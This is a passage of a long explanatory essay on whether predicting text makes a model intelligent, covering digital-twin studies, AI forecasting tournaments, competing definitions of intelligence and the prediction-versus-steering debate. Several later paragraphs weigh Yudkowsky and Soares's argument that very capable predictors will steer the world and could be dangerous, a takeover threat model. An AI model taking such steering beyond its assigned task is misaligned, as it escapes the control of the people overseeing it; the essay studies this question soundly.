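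Participants' choices in the experiments are also much easier to predict from text than the diarist's shopping. The participants pick from a short list, and the transcript contains almost everything the experimenter told them. Someone walking through town has more options, and nobody writes most of them down.

### Predicting a group and predicting its members

Suppose that 40 out of 100 shoppers will buy a book. A predictor that gives each shopper a 40% chance of buying gets the total right, but its average log loss is 0.97 bits per person. A predictor that gives the 40 buyers a 100% chance and everyone else 0% has no loss. The two are equally useful for deciding how many books to order, but the second is much more useful for predicting what a particular shopper will do.

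*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses shuffling to illustrate the difference between matching the average and spread of a group's answers and telling its members apart. Randomly reassigning a model's simulated answers among people leaves the average and spread unchanged but removes all information about individuals. A model can also give answers that are all too high and still put people in the right order.

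Several groups have tried to simulate particular people with models they call digital twins. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. People don't always give the same answers when they repeat a survey, so the researchers divided the model's accuracy by people's accuracy in reproducing their own earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the model scored 0.83 with only the interview and 0.86 when it also had other survey answers.

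Even a version given only demographic facts, such as a person's age and sex, scored 0.74. The interview-based model also scored 0.80 on a personality questionnaire and 0.66 on economic games. The lower score on the games may mean that what people do with money is harder to predict than what they say about themselves, though scores on such different tests are not strictly comparable.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with a different set of twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions on their personality, abilities, preferences and background. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share a particular article. They then gave a language model each person's earlier answers in its prompt and asked it the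 same new questions.

They measured accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap taken as a share of the scale's range. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the gap was one-sixth of the range and the accuracy was 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' and people's answers for each outcome, which shows whether people with higher answers had twins with higher answers.

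| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about a person was almost as accurate as one given 500 of their answers. The answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which means that the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare this to the correlation between height and intelligence.

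The twins were not especially good at predicting the group either. On average, their mean answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean, about as inaccurate as estimating it from the answers of ten people. They also varied less than people, relied on stereotypes and behaved too rationally.

Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. Nearly everyone would rather have a free holiday than a parking fine, so a model that predicts this preference for everyone gets a high correlation across the two questions for each person, even if it can't distinguish one person from another. Correlating across people for each question removes this advantage. Peng and colleagues also warn that both earlier tests of twins used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data.

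More recent models have not clearly solved the problem. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data and again found that the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. They then tried a study of what American party supporters think of each other, where knowing someone's party should help a lot. Newer models and more information about each person improved some results but didn't reliably let researchers question fewer people.

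These findings limit Sutskever's claim in practice. A model can learn a lot from text about what people tend to think and do, and still predict a particular person's answers poorly, even when given hundreds of that person's earlier ones. Part of the difficulty may be an entropy floor, if the earlier answers don't contain the information needed to predict the new ones, but the twins' stereotyping and excessive rationality are errors in the model.

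### Foreseeing an act and knowing what would change it

Suppose the diarist takes her large bag on half of her trips into town. She buys a book on 70% of the trips with the bag and 10% of the trips without it, so she still buys 40 books in 100 trips. A predictor that sees whether she has the bag can use this to reduce its average log loss from 0.97 bits to 0.68. But she takes the bag because she already plans to buy books. If a friend persuaded her to carry it on another day, she would be no more likely to visit the bookshop.

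A bookseller can predict a purchase by knowing only that large bags and book purchases go together, but has to know why they do to change what customers buy. A bookseller who had only the predictor might give away large bags to sell more books and find that sales don't rise.

Experiments can separate the two because researchers decide at random who gets the bag. Forecasting their results therefore directly tests whether a model can identify what would change people's behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, large studies have found that language models can recover some experimental findings and often the direction of an effect. They tend to exaggerate its size, and they do worse when the effect of one change depends on another. The original Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced about half of the effects tested. Training on the results of human experiments can improve predictions for new studies,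 much as it did for Centaur.

Sutton also told Patel, speaking of tokens, that "if you predict them, you don't influence them". This is true of pretraining, but a model can still learn what influences people, because text contains reports of experiments and many accounts of what people tried and how it turned out. For example, a model can learn that shops sell more when they cut their prices, without setting any prices itself. But during pretraining it can't try something that no one has tried and see the result. Whether intelligence includes the ability to influence events as well as predict them depends on how intelligence is defined.

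### Questions about events that haven't happened yet

Questions about future events test Sutton's claim directly, because nobody can have written down the answers yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run tournaments for AI systems, which it calls bots, since 2024. In spring 2026 the bots answered questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would register for a stock market listing before 15 March. Ten professional forecasters answered a third of the questions, and the platform hid their forecasts from the bots.

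Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, does the same for the professionals, and compares the two teams. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Average score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
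| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave an outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 73%. They would score −0.26 if the professionals gave it 60.2% instead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove the teams were equally good. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval over 99 shared questions ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been somewhat better.

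Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team made its forecasts worse, and the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

A second comparison uses superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been unusually accurate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The best system was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Cassi's system was ahead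 of the superforecasters on the market questions too.

But the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate statistically to compare them with newer systems. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected to this comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its criticisms are reasonable. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment also pointed out that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, which suggests that it was mostly copying them.

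*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a forecaster who submitted the market price from the prompt unchanged would score about 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, though on only 57 questions, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of entries tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

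A system that forecasts less accurately than a market price can still improve on that price when the two are combined. The *AIA Forecaster* (2025) matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets. Its forecasts and the market's together were more accurate than the market's alone, so the system must have used some information that the price didn't reflect.

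Some sceptics have changed their minds. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition open to people, he judged that the models were close to the best humans. By then he had begun working with a company that makes one of the bots.

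### How much of this is text prediction

According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), an AI superforecaster is usually a leading model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a long research process. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then evaluates their reasoning. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament at Metaculus, runs several kinds of news search and web research before it forecasts, then combines the results of several runs. Even Metaculus's own simpler bots get a summary of the news, and their prompt includes advice to give extra weight to the status quo.

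These systems predict events about as well as expert forecasters do, so Sutton's claim is wrong if it applies to everything built on a language model. But their success doesn't show that learning to predict text is enough to predict events, because their models have also gone through post-training and the systems use news reports.

Models do much worse without this help. ForecastBench also tests models without search tools. Dominus reports that on market questions these models typically scored 51.5 when the prompt didn't include the market price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying it. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a similar result from 2023, when single models without access to current information did little better than chance.

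However, poor results without search are not good evidence that a model has learned nothing about the world, because its training text may have ended months before the question was asked. A skilled forecaster who had seen no news for those months would also struggle to predict next week's vote. Search lowers the entropy floor by supplying recent facts, but the system still needs some ability to judge what they imply.

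Search doesn't remove every error. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested AI agents on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, a date after their models' training data ends, and let them search only material published before that date. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. This doesn't by itself show that the agents forecast badly, because a forecaster who says 75% about every question and is right 75% of the time also does worse than a constant 50% on a quarter of them.

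Keeping the rest of the system the same helps show how much the model itself contributes. In the spring, Metaculus compared 65 of its own bots, all with the same general prompt. The best, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a high reasoning setting, averaged 11.3 points against the others. The twelfth-ranked bot, which used DeepSeek V3.1 and the same news service, averaged 5.9. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 with a high reasoning setting and 6.5 without it, though the margins of error overlap. The model therefore seems to matter even when the news source is the same. But this needs checking for each system, since *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes cases where removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it. All the models near the top of the Metaculus comparison had gone through post-training, so their scores reflect both what they learned from predicting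 text and what developers taught them afterwards.

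## What intelligence means in these arguments, and whether the conclusion follows

The best AI forecasting systems predict events about as well as expert forecasters, but whether this makes them as intelligent as the experts depends on what "intelligence" means. Premise 3 of the argument about text, that the abilities a good predictor needs are intelligence, also depends on the definition. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky discussed 71 definitions collected by Shane Legg, later a senior researcher at Google DeepMind. Yudkowsky dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts" and found the 18 from AI researchers more useful.

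Claims about superintelligence rely on different definitions of intelligence. Some definitions measure how well a system reaches goals or how accurately it predicts, and others measure how many abilities it has or how efficiently it learns.

### Reaching goals

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the most exact definition. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when the environment tosses two coins, and it wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. An agent that kept count of the results could notice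 that the coins were biased and change its guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
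- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. A 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

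The measure strongly favours breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions earned rewards and usually repeats the best one, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

A text predictor would do well in an environment that rewarded accurate predictions of human text. But describing such an environment takes a very long program, so success there adds almost nothing to the total. The environment is also passive, because the agent's predictions don't change what comes next. Legg and Hutter criticised an earlier test of letter sequences, such as "a, d, g, j", for using only passive environments. They wrote that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

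Prediction is still an important part of their theory. The agent with the highest possible score, which they call AIXI, predicts what the environment would probably do after each possible course of action, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but its design includes things a text predictor lacks: a reward to aim for, a way of searching through actions, and predictions about the consequences of its own acts. A model in pretraining predicts text that someone else has already written.

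In his 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed a measure of an agent's optimization power that needs only a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them. He divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved by the number of all possible outcomes. Minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction is the agent's optimization power in bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second-best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits.

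Suppose someone wants ten books in alphabetical order. There are 3,628,800 ways to arrange them, and only one is right, so sorting them counts as 21.8 bits of optimization. If the next-best arrangements are the nine with a single neighbouring pair swapped, reaching one of those counts as 18.5 bits. If the person had wanted a particular jumbled order, an observer who didn't know this would see no optimization in the result.

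Commenters on the post objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and that the measure ignores the number of attempts. Someone who reshuffled the books until they were in order would also get 21.8 bits, after about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to reach goals in many different domains without using too many resources, and had not meant bits alone to measure it.

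It is hard to place a text predictor on this scale without deciding what its goal is. The goal could be low log loss, but then much of the optimization happened during training, before the finished model read the text. Yudkowsky noted a similar difficulty with Deep Blue, because its programmers did their work once, when they built it, while the program has to work out each game separately.

### Prediction and steering

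In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to defining an engine as anything that turns other forms of energy into motion. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both do an engine's work. By the same standard, the stock market and the chess program Stockfish each do a narrow part of the work of intelligence. The stock market predicts share prices, and Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate.

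The supplement separates prediction from steering because only prediction has a single standard of success. Two good predictors with the same information will give similar probabilities, since both are trying to match the same reality. But good generals on opposite sides of a war will steer towards different results, so judging how well each one steers requires knowing their goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, it implies that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function, a measure of how much it values each outcome. The probabilities can be more or less accurate, but the theorem does not determine the values.

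Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reaches a similar definition by comparing six definitions, including IQ scores, reward, learning efficiency and prediction. He finds that prediction explains a great deal but not how predictions lead to useful behaviour, so he combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from predictions. For example, a sailor who predicts a storm perfectly but stays at sea has only the ability to predict.

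### Range and speed of learning

Other definitions compare a system with people across many abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It also summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as an AI whose thinking is far better than people's in "virtually all domains of interest".

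To measure this, they use ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to correlate in people. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision and several kinds of memory. Each is worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both models are now old, but their scores on individual abilities show how uneven an AI's abilities can be. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

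François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, objects to treating skill as intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are from what it has seen. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, a system can be highly skilled yet have almost no ability to handle anything new. Chollet has described intelligence as a process and skill as its output. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which quotes that remark, accepts learning efficiency as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

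*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Chollet's definition is hard to satisfy just by adding training data, because it compares systems by how much data they need. The paper also warns that the ARC-AGI benchmarks may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle instead of intelligence in general.

### The necessity claim under each definition

The necessity claim is that good prediction takes at least the producer's intelligence. To test it, suppose a system gets very close to the entropy floor on some body of text. The table shows how much this would settle under each definition.

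| Definition | What it measures | What the score would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | Accuracy of probabilities | Intelligence at predicting that text, by definition |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward in all computable environments, with simple ones counting most | Almost nothing, since the text is one complicated environment |
| Optimization power | How few outcomes are as good as the one achieved | Nothing until someone specifies the goal |
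| Efficient cross-domain optimization | Reaching goals in many domains with few resources | Nothing about resources used or goals outside the text |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Exceeding people in virtually all domains | How well the system predicts in the domains the text covers |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Prediction and steering | The prediction half, for that text |
| Chollet | Efficiency at acquiring skills | Very little, because the score leaves out how much training it took |
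| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human cognitive abilities | Only the abilities needed to predict that text |

If intelligence is just prediction, the better predictor of a text is by definition more intelligent at that task. GPT-2 small would then be more intelligent than people at predicting web pages, although it writes less coherently. The comparison also has to give both sides the same information. A model that has to predict a laboratory result can't be fairly compared with a doctor who has already seen it.

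When the predictor and the producer of a text have equal information, the necessity claim means that anything that predicts the text at least as well as its producer is at least as intelligent at predicting it. This is true, but we can't infer from it whether the system can diagnose a patient or plan a day's work. To reach a more interesting conclusion, one has to define intelligence more broadly and then show that a good predictor also has the other abilities the definition includes.

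The best case for such a step relies on how much the internet covers. Yudkowsky's original thought experiment involved predicting all of it, including papers on medicine and physics, legal judgments, chess games and quarrels between friends. A system close to the entropy floor on all of these would predict excellently in most of the domains that interest people, which would be strong evidence of breadth, at least in prediction.

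However, a good average score doesn't guarantee a good score in every domain. Suppose a system's average loss is 0.001 bits per token above the floor. If one token in a thousand comes from organic chemistry, the system's loss could be a full bit above the floor on each of those tokens and at the floor on all the others. The smaller a domain's share of the text, the larger the error in that domain can be for a given average. Establishing breadth therefore requires testing the domains separately.

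Learning speed raises a different problem, because it depends on what counts as experience. Llama 3 trained on more than 100,000 times as much text as a typical child encounters by age 12, which makes it look very inefficient by Chollet's standard. But a trained model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt. If those examples are its only experience and everything from pretraining counts as built-in knowledge, it looks like a much faster learner. Chollet's definition takes both experience and built-in knowledge into account, so the training still counts when it is relabelled. But relabelling it makes the comparison with people harder, because they also start with whatever evolution has built into them.

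### What "as smart as" requires

Saying that a model is as smart as a doctor requires a way to rank the two. A list of abilities gives a ranking if one of them is at least as good as the other at everything on the list, but it often gives none if each is better at something.

Suppose a model scores 90 for medical knowledge and 10 for remembering patients from week to week, while a doctor scores 60 for each. With equal weights, the doctor wins by 60 to 50. If knowledge counts for three-quarters of the total, the model wins by 70 to 60. They tie when knowledge has 62.5% of the weight. The scores provide no basis for choosing one weight over another.

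GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 available points on general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 28 of 70 on the other seven abilities. It therefore comes close to a well-educated adult only if the first three abilities get most of the weight. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weights other than their own would be reasonable. They recommend reporting the whole profile, since a system that scores 90% overall could still be unable to remember anything new.

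Psychologists have argued over a similar question for more than a century. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, describe how Charles Spearman proposed a general factor behind people's test scores in 1904, and Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate abilities in 1938. Later theories combined the two, placing a general factor above more specific ones. When people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, a single number summarises their scores fairly well, even if the weight given to each test is somewhat arbitrary. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using this literature.

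A single number may summarise a machine less well than it does a person. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests are designed on the assumption that the test-taker isn't a collection of programs written to answer IQ questions. Such a collection could get a respectable score and be useless at everything else. But Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many abilities of AI systems rise with the computing power used in pretraining, so something like a general factor may exist among models too. That would help to rank models against one another but not against people, because every ability could improve with computing power while each model remained far better than people at vocabulary and far worse at remembering what happened last week.

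Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the problem of incomparable profiles by giving every agent a single score. But the score depends on how environments are weighted, and the weights depend on which computer one uses to measure the length of programs. Changing computers alters an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable choices. Even ten bits, though, would change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could reverse the order of two agents with different strengths. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly either, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. So although the formula puts all agents in order, it doesn't establish where human writers rank, and Legg and Hutter weren't even sure that a person would score much higher than some machine learning programs.

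Bostrom's definition largely avoids the need for weights, because a superintelligence has to exceed people in nearly every domain, though people would still have to agree on the domains of interest. But the definition doesn't give a way to rank the many systems that exceed people in some domains and not in others. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 discussion among philosophers on Leiter Reports, one commenter describes current models as "uncanny partial agents", more powerful than people in some ways and less powerful in others. The ceiling claim may be false for one ability of such a system and still undecided for another.

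### A weather forecaster and a lookup table

Suppose a farmer writes "rain" or "dry" in a diary every evening, and it rains on 30% of days. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance every morning has an average log loss of 0.88 bits. A forecasting program gives rain a 90% chance on a quarter of days and 10% on the others, and it rains exactly that often in each group. Its average loss is 0.47 bits. If the farmer forecasts rain by looking at the clouds and has a higher average loss than the program, then the program predicts the diary better than the farmer could have that morning.

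If intelligence is prediction, the program is more intelligent than the farmer about local rain. It is not more intelligent by any definition that measures breadth, because the farmer can also mend a tractor, bargain with a buyer and write the diary.

Steering requires a goal and a choice of acts as well as a forecast, so the same forecast can lead to opposite decisions that are both right. Suppose covering the hay costs £5, and the program gives rain a 10% chance. A farmer whose uncovered hay would lose £100 in value if it rained faces an expected loss of £10 and should cover it. A neighbour who would lose only £20 faces an expected loss of £2 and should leave it uncovered.

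The extra step can be very small. A programmer could make the forecaster decide for either farmer by adding one line that multiplies the chance of rain by the possible loss and compares the result with £5. This works because there are only two options and someone has already stated what each one costs. Planning the farm's whole year is much harder, because the system would have to generate the options itself and predict the result of each. Even a perfect rain forecast would supply only part of what it needed.

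Better forecasting therefore makes a system more useful for steering, sometimes without any other change. But a better forecaster doesn't necessarily steer better than a worse one. A farmer who has a good barn but is mediocre at predicting the weather may save more hay than a program that gives perfect probabilities but can't move anything.

A lookup table tests the necessity claim more directly. The claim covers every possible predictor, including a table that lists every possible passage with the true probabilities of the next token. This system predicts by finding the passage and reading out the entry, so it reaches the entropy floor without doing anything that resembles medicine or astronomy. No one could make such a table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different passages of only ten tokens.

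The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table in 1981 to object to the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its typed conversation passes for a person's. A commenter on Leiter Reports repeats the objection, arguing that such a table would not be intelligent at all and that only the people who programmed it were. The commenter says that people attribute intelligence to each other based on both the behaviour they see and their knowledge that a human brain produced it.

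Legg and Hutter accept the opposite conclusion. By their definition, an agent that succeeds in a huge range of environments is highly intelligent, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table. A table of the next words in human texts would not score high, because it can only supply next words. A larger table that listed the best action in every situation would.

The other definitions disagree about whether the table is intelligent for the same reasons. By Chollet's standard, it has no intelligence, because it starts with enormous skill and acquires none. It fails Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency because it uses far too many resources. Anyone who finds the table obviously stupid is using a definition that depends on how a system works or where its skill came from, and by that kind of definition the necessity claim is false.

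People make similar judgements about animals. Pothos and Widdows mention that pigeons can find their way home from more than 100 kilometres away, but that nobody calls an individual pigeon intelligent for it, because evolution gives the skill to most members of the species. The table's skill likewise came from whoever filled it in.

Defenders of the necessity claim could reply that real predictors are far too small to be lookup tables, so they have to work out their predictions. This is a good reply for most text, but some very small programs predict well because their input already contains the results of other people's work. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that today's share price is about the best guess available for tomorrow's. A program that takes today's price and allows for the usual amount of daily movement will therefore be hard to beat at predicting tomorrow's price, and may come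 close to the entropy floor. The market that produces those prices is made up of millions of traders, many of them experts, while the program has no information about any company beyond its share price.

This is a better counterexample than Block's because anyone could write the program in a few minutes. It shows that the necessity claim can fail even when "predicting well" means coming close to the lowest possible error. The claim is more plausible for text such as a physics exam, where the question doesn't contain the answer and a predictor of limited size has to find a method. Even then, a method good enough for the exam may require only some of the examiner's abilities.

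### Whether good prediction requires steering

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction and steering can't stay separate in a very capable system. First, predicting the physical world sometimes requires a new theory, and finding it may require designing and running experiments. A researcher halfway through building the apparatus may discover that it needs stronger magnets and have to change the plan. Second, prediction requires steering inside the mind, because a system has to choose which thoughts to pursue and in what order. They conclude that nobody can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

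The argument about experiments concerns a system that, after pretraining, can take actions and is asked for the most accurate predictions possible. It doesn't apply to pretraining itself, because a model can't order magnets for an experiment while it is predicting text.

The argument about choosing thoughts applies more widely. A system that factors 10403 by the shortcut, instead of trying one prime after another, is steering its own calculation. But simple predictors, such as the lookup table and the program that counts past ammonia results, just follow fixed steps. So prediction doesn't logically require steering, though predicting hard things with limited resources probably does.

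Steering a calculation towards the right answer is also different from steering the world. In a calculation, the goal is accuracy, which the training objective already supplies. The argument doesn't show that a system that is good at finding factors will have goals outside arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments for that, which they give elsewhere in the book.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, objects that the argument about experiments only shows that systems unable to act can't make certain predictions. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, but it still won't control the weather. The review adds that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. To steer, a system also needs feedback, memory, lasting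 goals and a means of acting.

These examples are correct, and they refute the idea that anything that can predict an event can also bring it about. They don't fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who claimed only that the best predictors will have to steer something. A weather model that runs experiments has to choose where to send its balloons and may have to persuade someone to pay for them, so it is steering something even if it has no effect on the rain. The review in effect grants that the most accurate predictors must be able to act, which is much of what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to establish. The remaining dispute is over how far a system's ability to act would extend beyond the experiments it needed.

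The review is less convincing when it describes language models as prediction without steering and says that AI agents get their goals and plans from traditional, hand-written programs. Developers now train models with rewards for completing tasks, so the planning comes partly from training. A commenter on Leiter Reports cites research in which models that reason in writing set subgoals and return to them when one approach fails. Because these models were also trained with rewards, their abilities are poor evidence about whether predicting text is enough to produce steering.

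Some philosophers think that intelligence requires more than pursuing a goal someone else has set. The discussion on Leiter Reports began with an article by David Danks and three co-authors, who argue that language models already have general intelligence and don't need agency for it. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. One commenter objects that a calculator is good at arithmetic but gets all its goals from its user. In a new situation no one has said what the task is, so a generally intelligent system would have to decide for itself what was worth doing.

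The reply was that companies have good reason not to sell models that invent their own goals, so the lack of such goals may be due more to product choices than to technical limits. That may well be right, but the commenter's requirement is stricter than most of the definitions in the table. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment determines what earns a reward. Hendrycks and colleagues measure abilities with tasks that examiners set. A system could get full marks on either measure without choosing a goal of its own.

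### The charge of circularity

Reason also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition. If intelligence includes steering the world, then a superintelligent AI would act on the world by definition, and saying so doesn't predict how any actual machine will behave.

*If Anyone Builds It* contains a reply to this kind of objection. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "words are just words" and that readers are free to define intelligence differently elsewhere. Their definition only specifies what the book's claims mean. In the book, "artificial intelligence" means artificial prediction and steering, not book learning or consciousness.

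This reply is fair as far as it goes. A definition can't bring a machine into existence, so the book still has to show that companies will build systems that predict and steer better than people. If it does, those systems are equally dangerous whether or not we call them intelligent. The argument becomes circular only if someone shows that a system is intelligent in one sense and then concludes that it is intelligent in another.

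The argument from text prediction makes it easy to switch between two meanings of "intelligence". Someone may show that a model predicts text better than people do, call this superhuman intelligence, and then conclude that the model can outmanoeuvre people, because intelligence includes steering. "Intelligence" means only prediction in the first step but includes steering in the last. The conclusion therefore follows only if a system that predicts text better than people also steers better than people. Nobody has shown that, and GPT-2 small is a counterexample.

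Chen describes a similar confusion in the history of probability. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap found that people arguing about the right definition of "probability" were mostly defending two different concepts. One was how strongly evidence supports a statement, and the other was how often something happens in the long run. Carnap thought that neither could replace the other and that no broader concept covered both. He also held that a definition of this kind should be judged by how well it serves a given purpose, not by whether it is true. By that standard, Yudkowsky and Soares's definition suits questions about what an AI might do to the world better than questions about what a model learns from predicting text.

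Reason's last objection is that markets also meet the definition. They predict shortages through prices and steer resources towards the uses people value most. No one designed them as a whole or fully understands them, and they have brought prosperity instead of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this, since they use the stock market as an example of narrow intelligence. The example shows that a system that predicts and steers well isn't necessarily dangerous. But a market moves resources only when someone is willing to pay, so its goals come from people, and it is weak evidence about a system whose goals came from training.

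The review also argues that some complex systems are impossible to predict efficiently, so a superintelligence would face many of the same uncertainties as human planners. Log loss has a similar limit, since no predictor can do better than the entropy floor. Such unpredictability limits how much control any intelligence could have, but it doesn't imply that people are already near the limit. For example, a forecaster could be far better than every human meteorologist and still not know whether it will rain in six months.

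## What models trained on chess games and planetary orbits learned

Chess players have ratings, so researchers can compare a model's skill with that of the people whose moves it learned to predict. In simulated solar systems, researchers know the exact law behind every number in the training text. They can use both settings to test the attainment claim, one skill at a time, on models trained only to predict.

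A model might get past its producers in at least four ways:

- Averaging out errors: if people make different mistakes, their most common choice can be better than any one person's choices.
- Combining specialists: a model can learn law from lawyers and medicine from doctors.
- Finding the underlying law: a model can pick up a regularity that the people who kept the records never noticed.
- Imagining someone wiser: a model can work out what a person more capable than any of its writers would do, as Sutskever suggested in 2023.

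### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each game was a line of text with the moves and the result, which the models processed one character at a time. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

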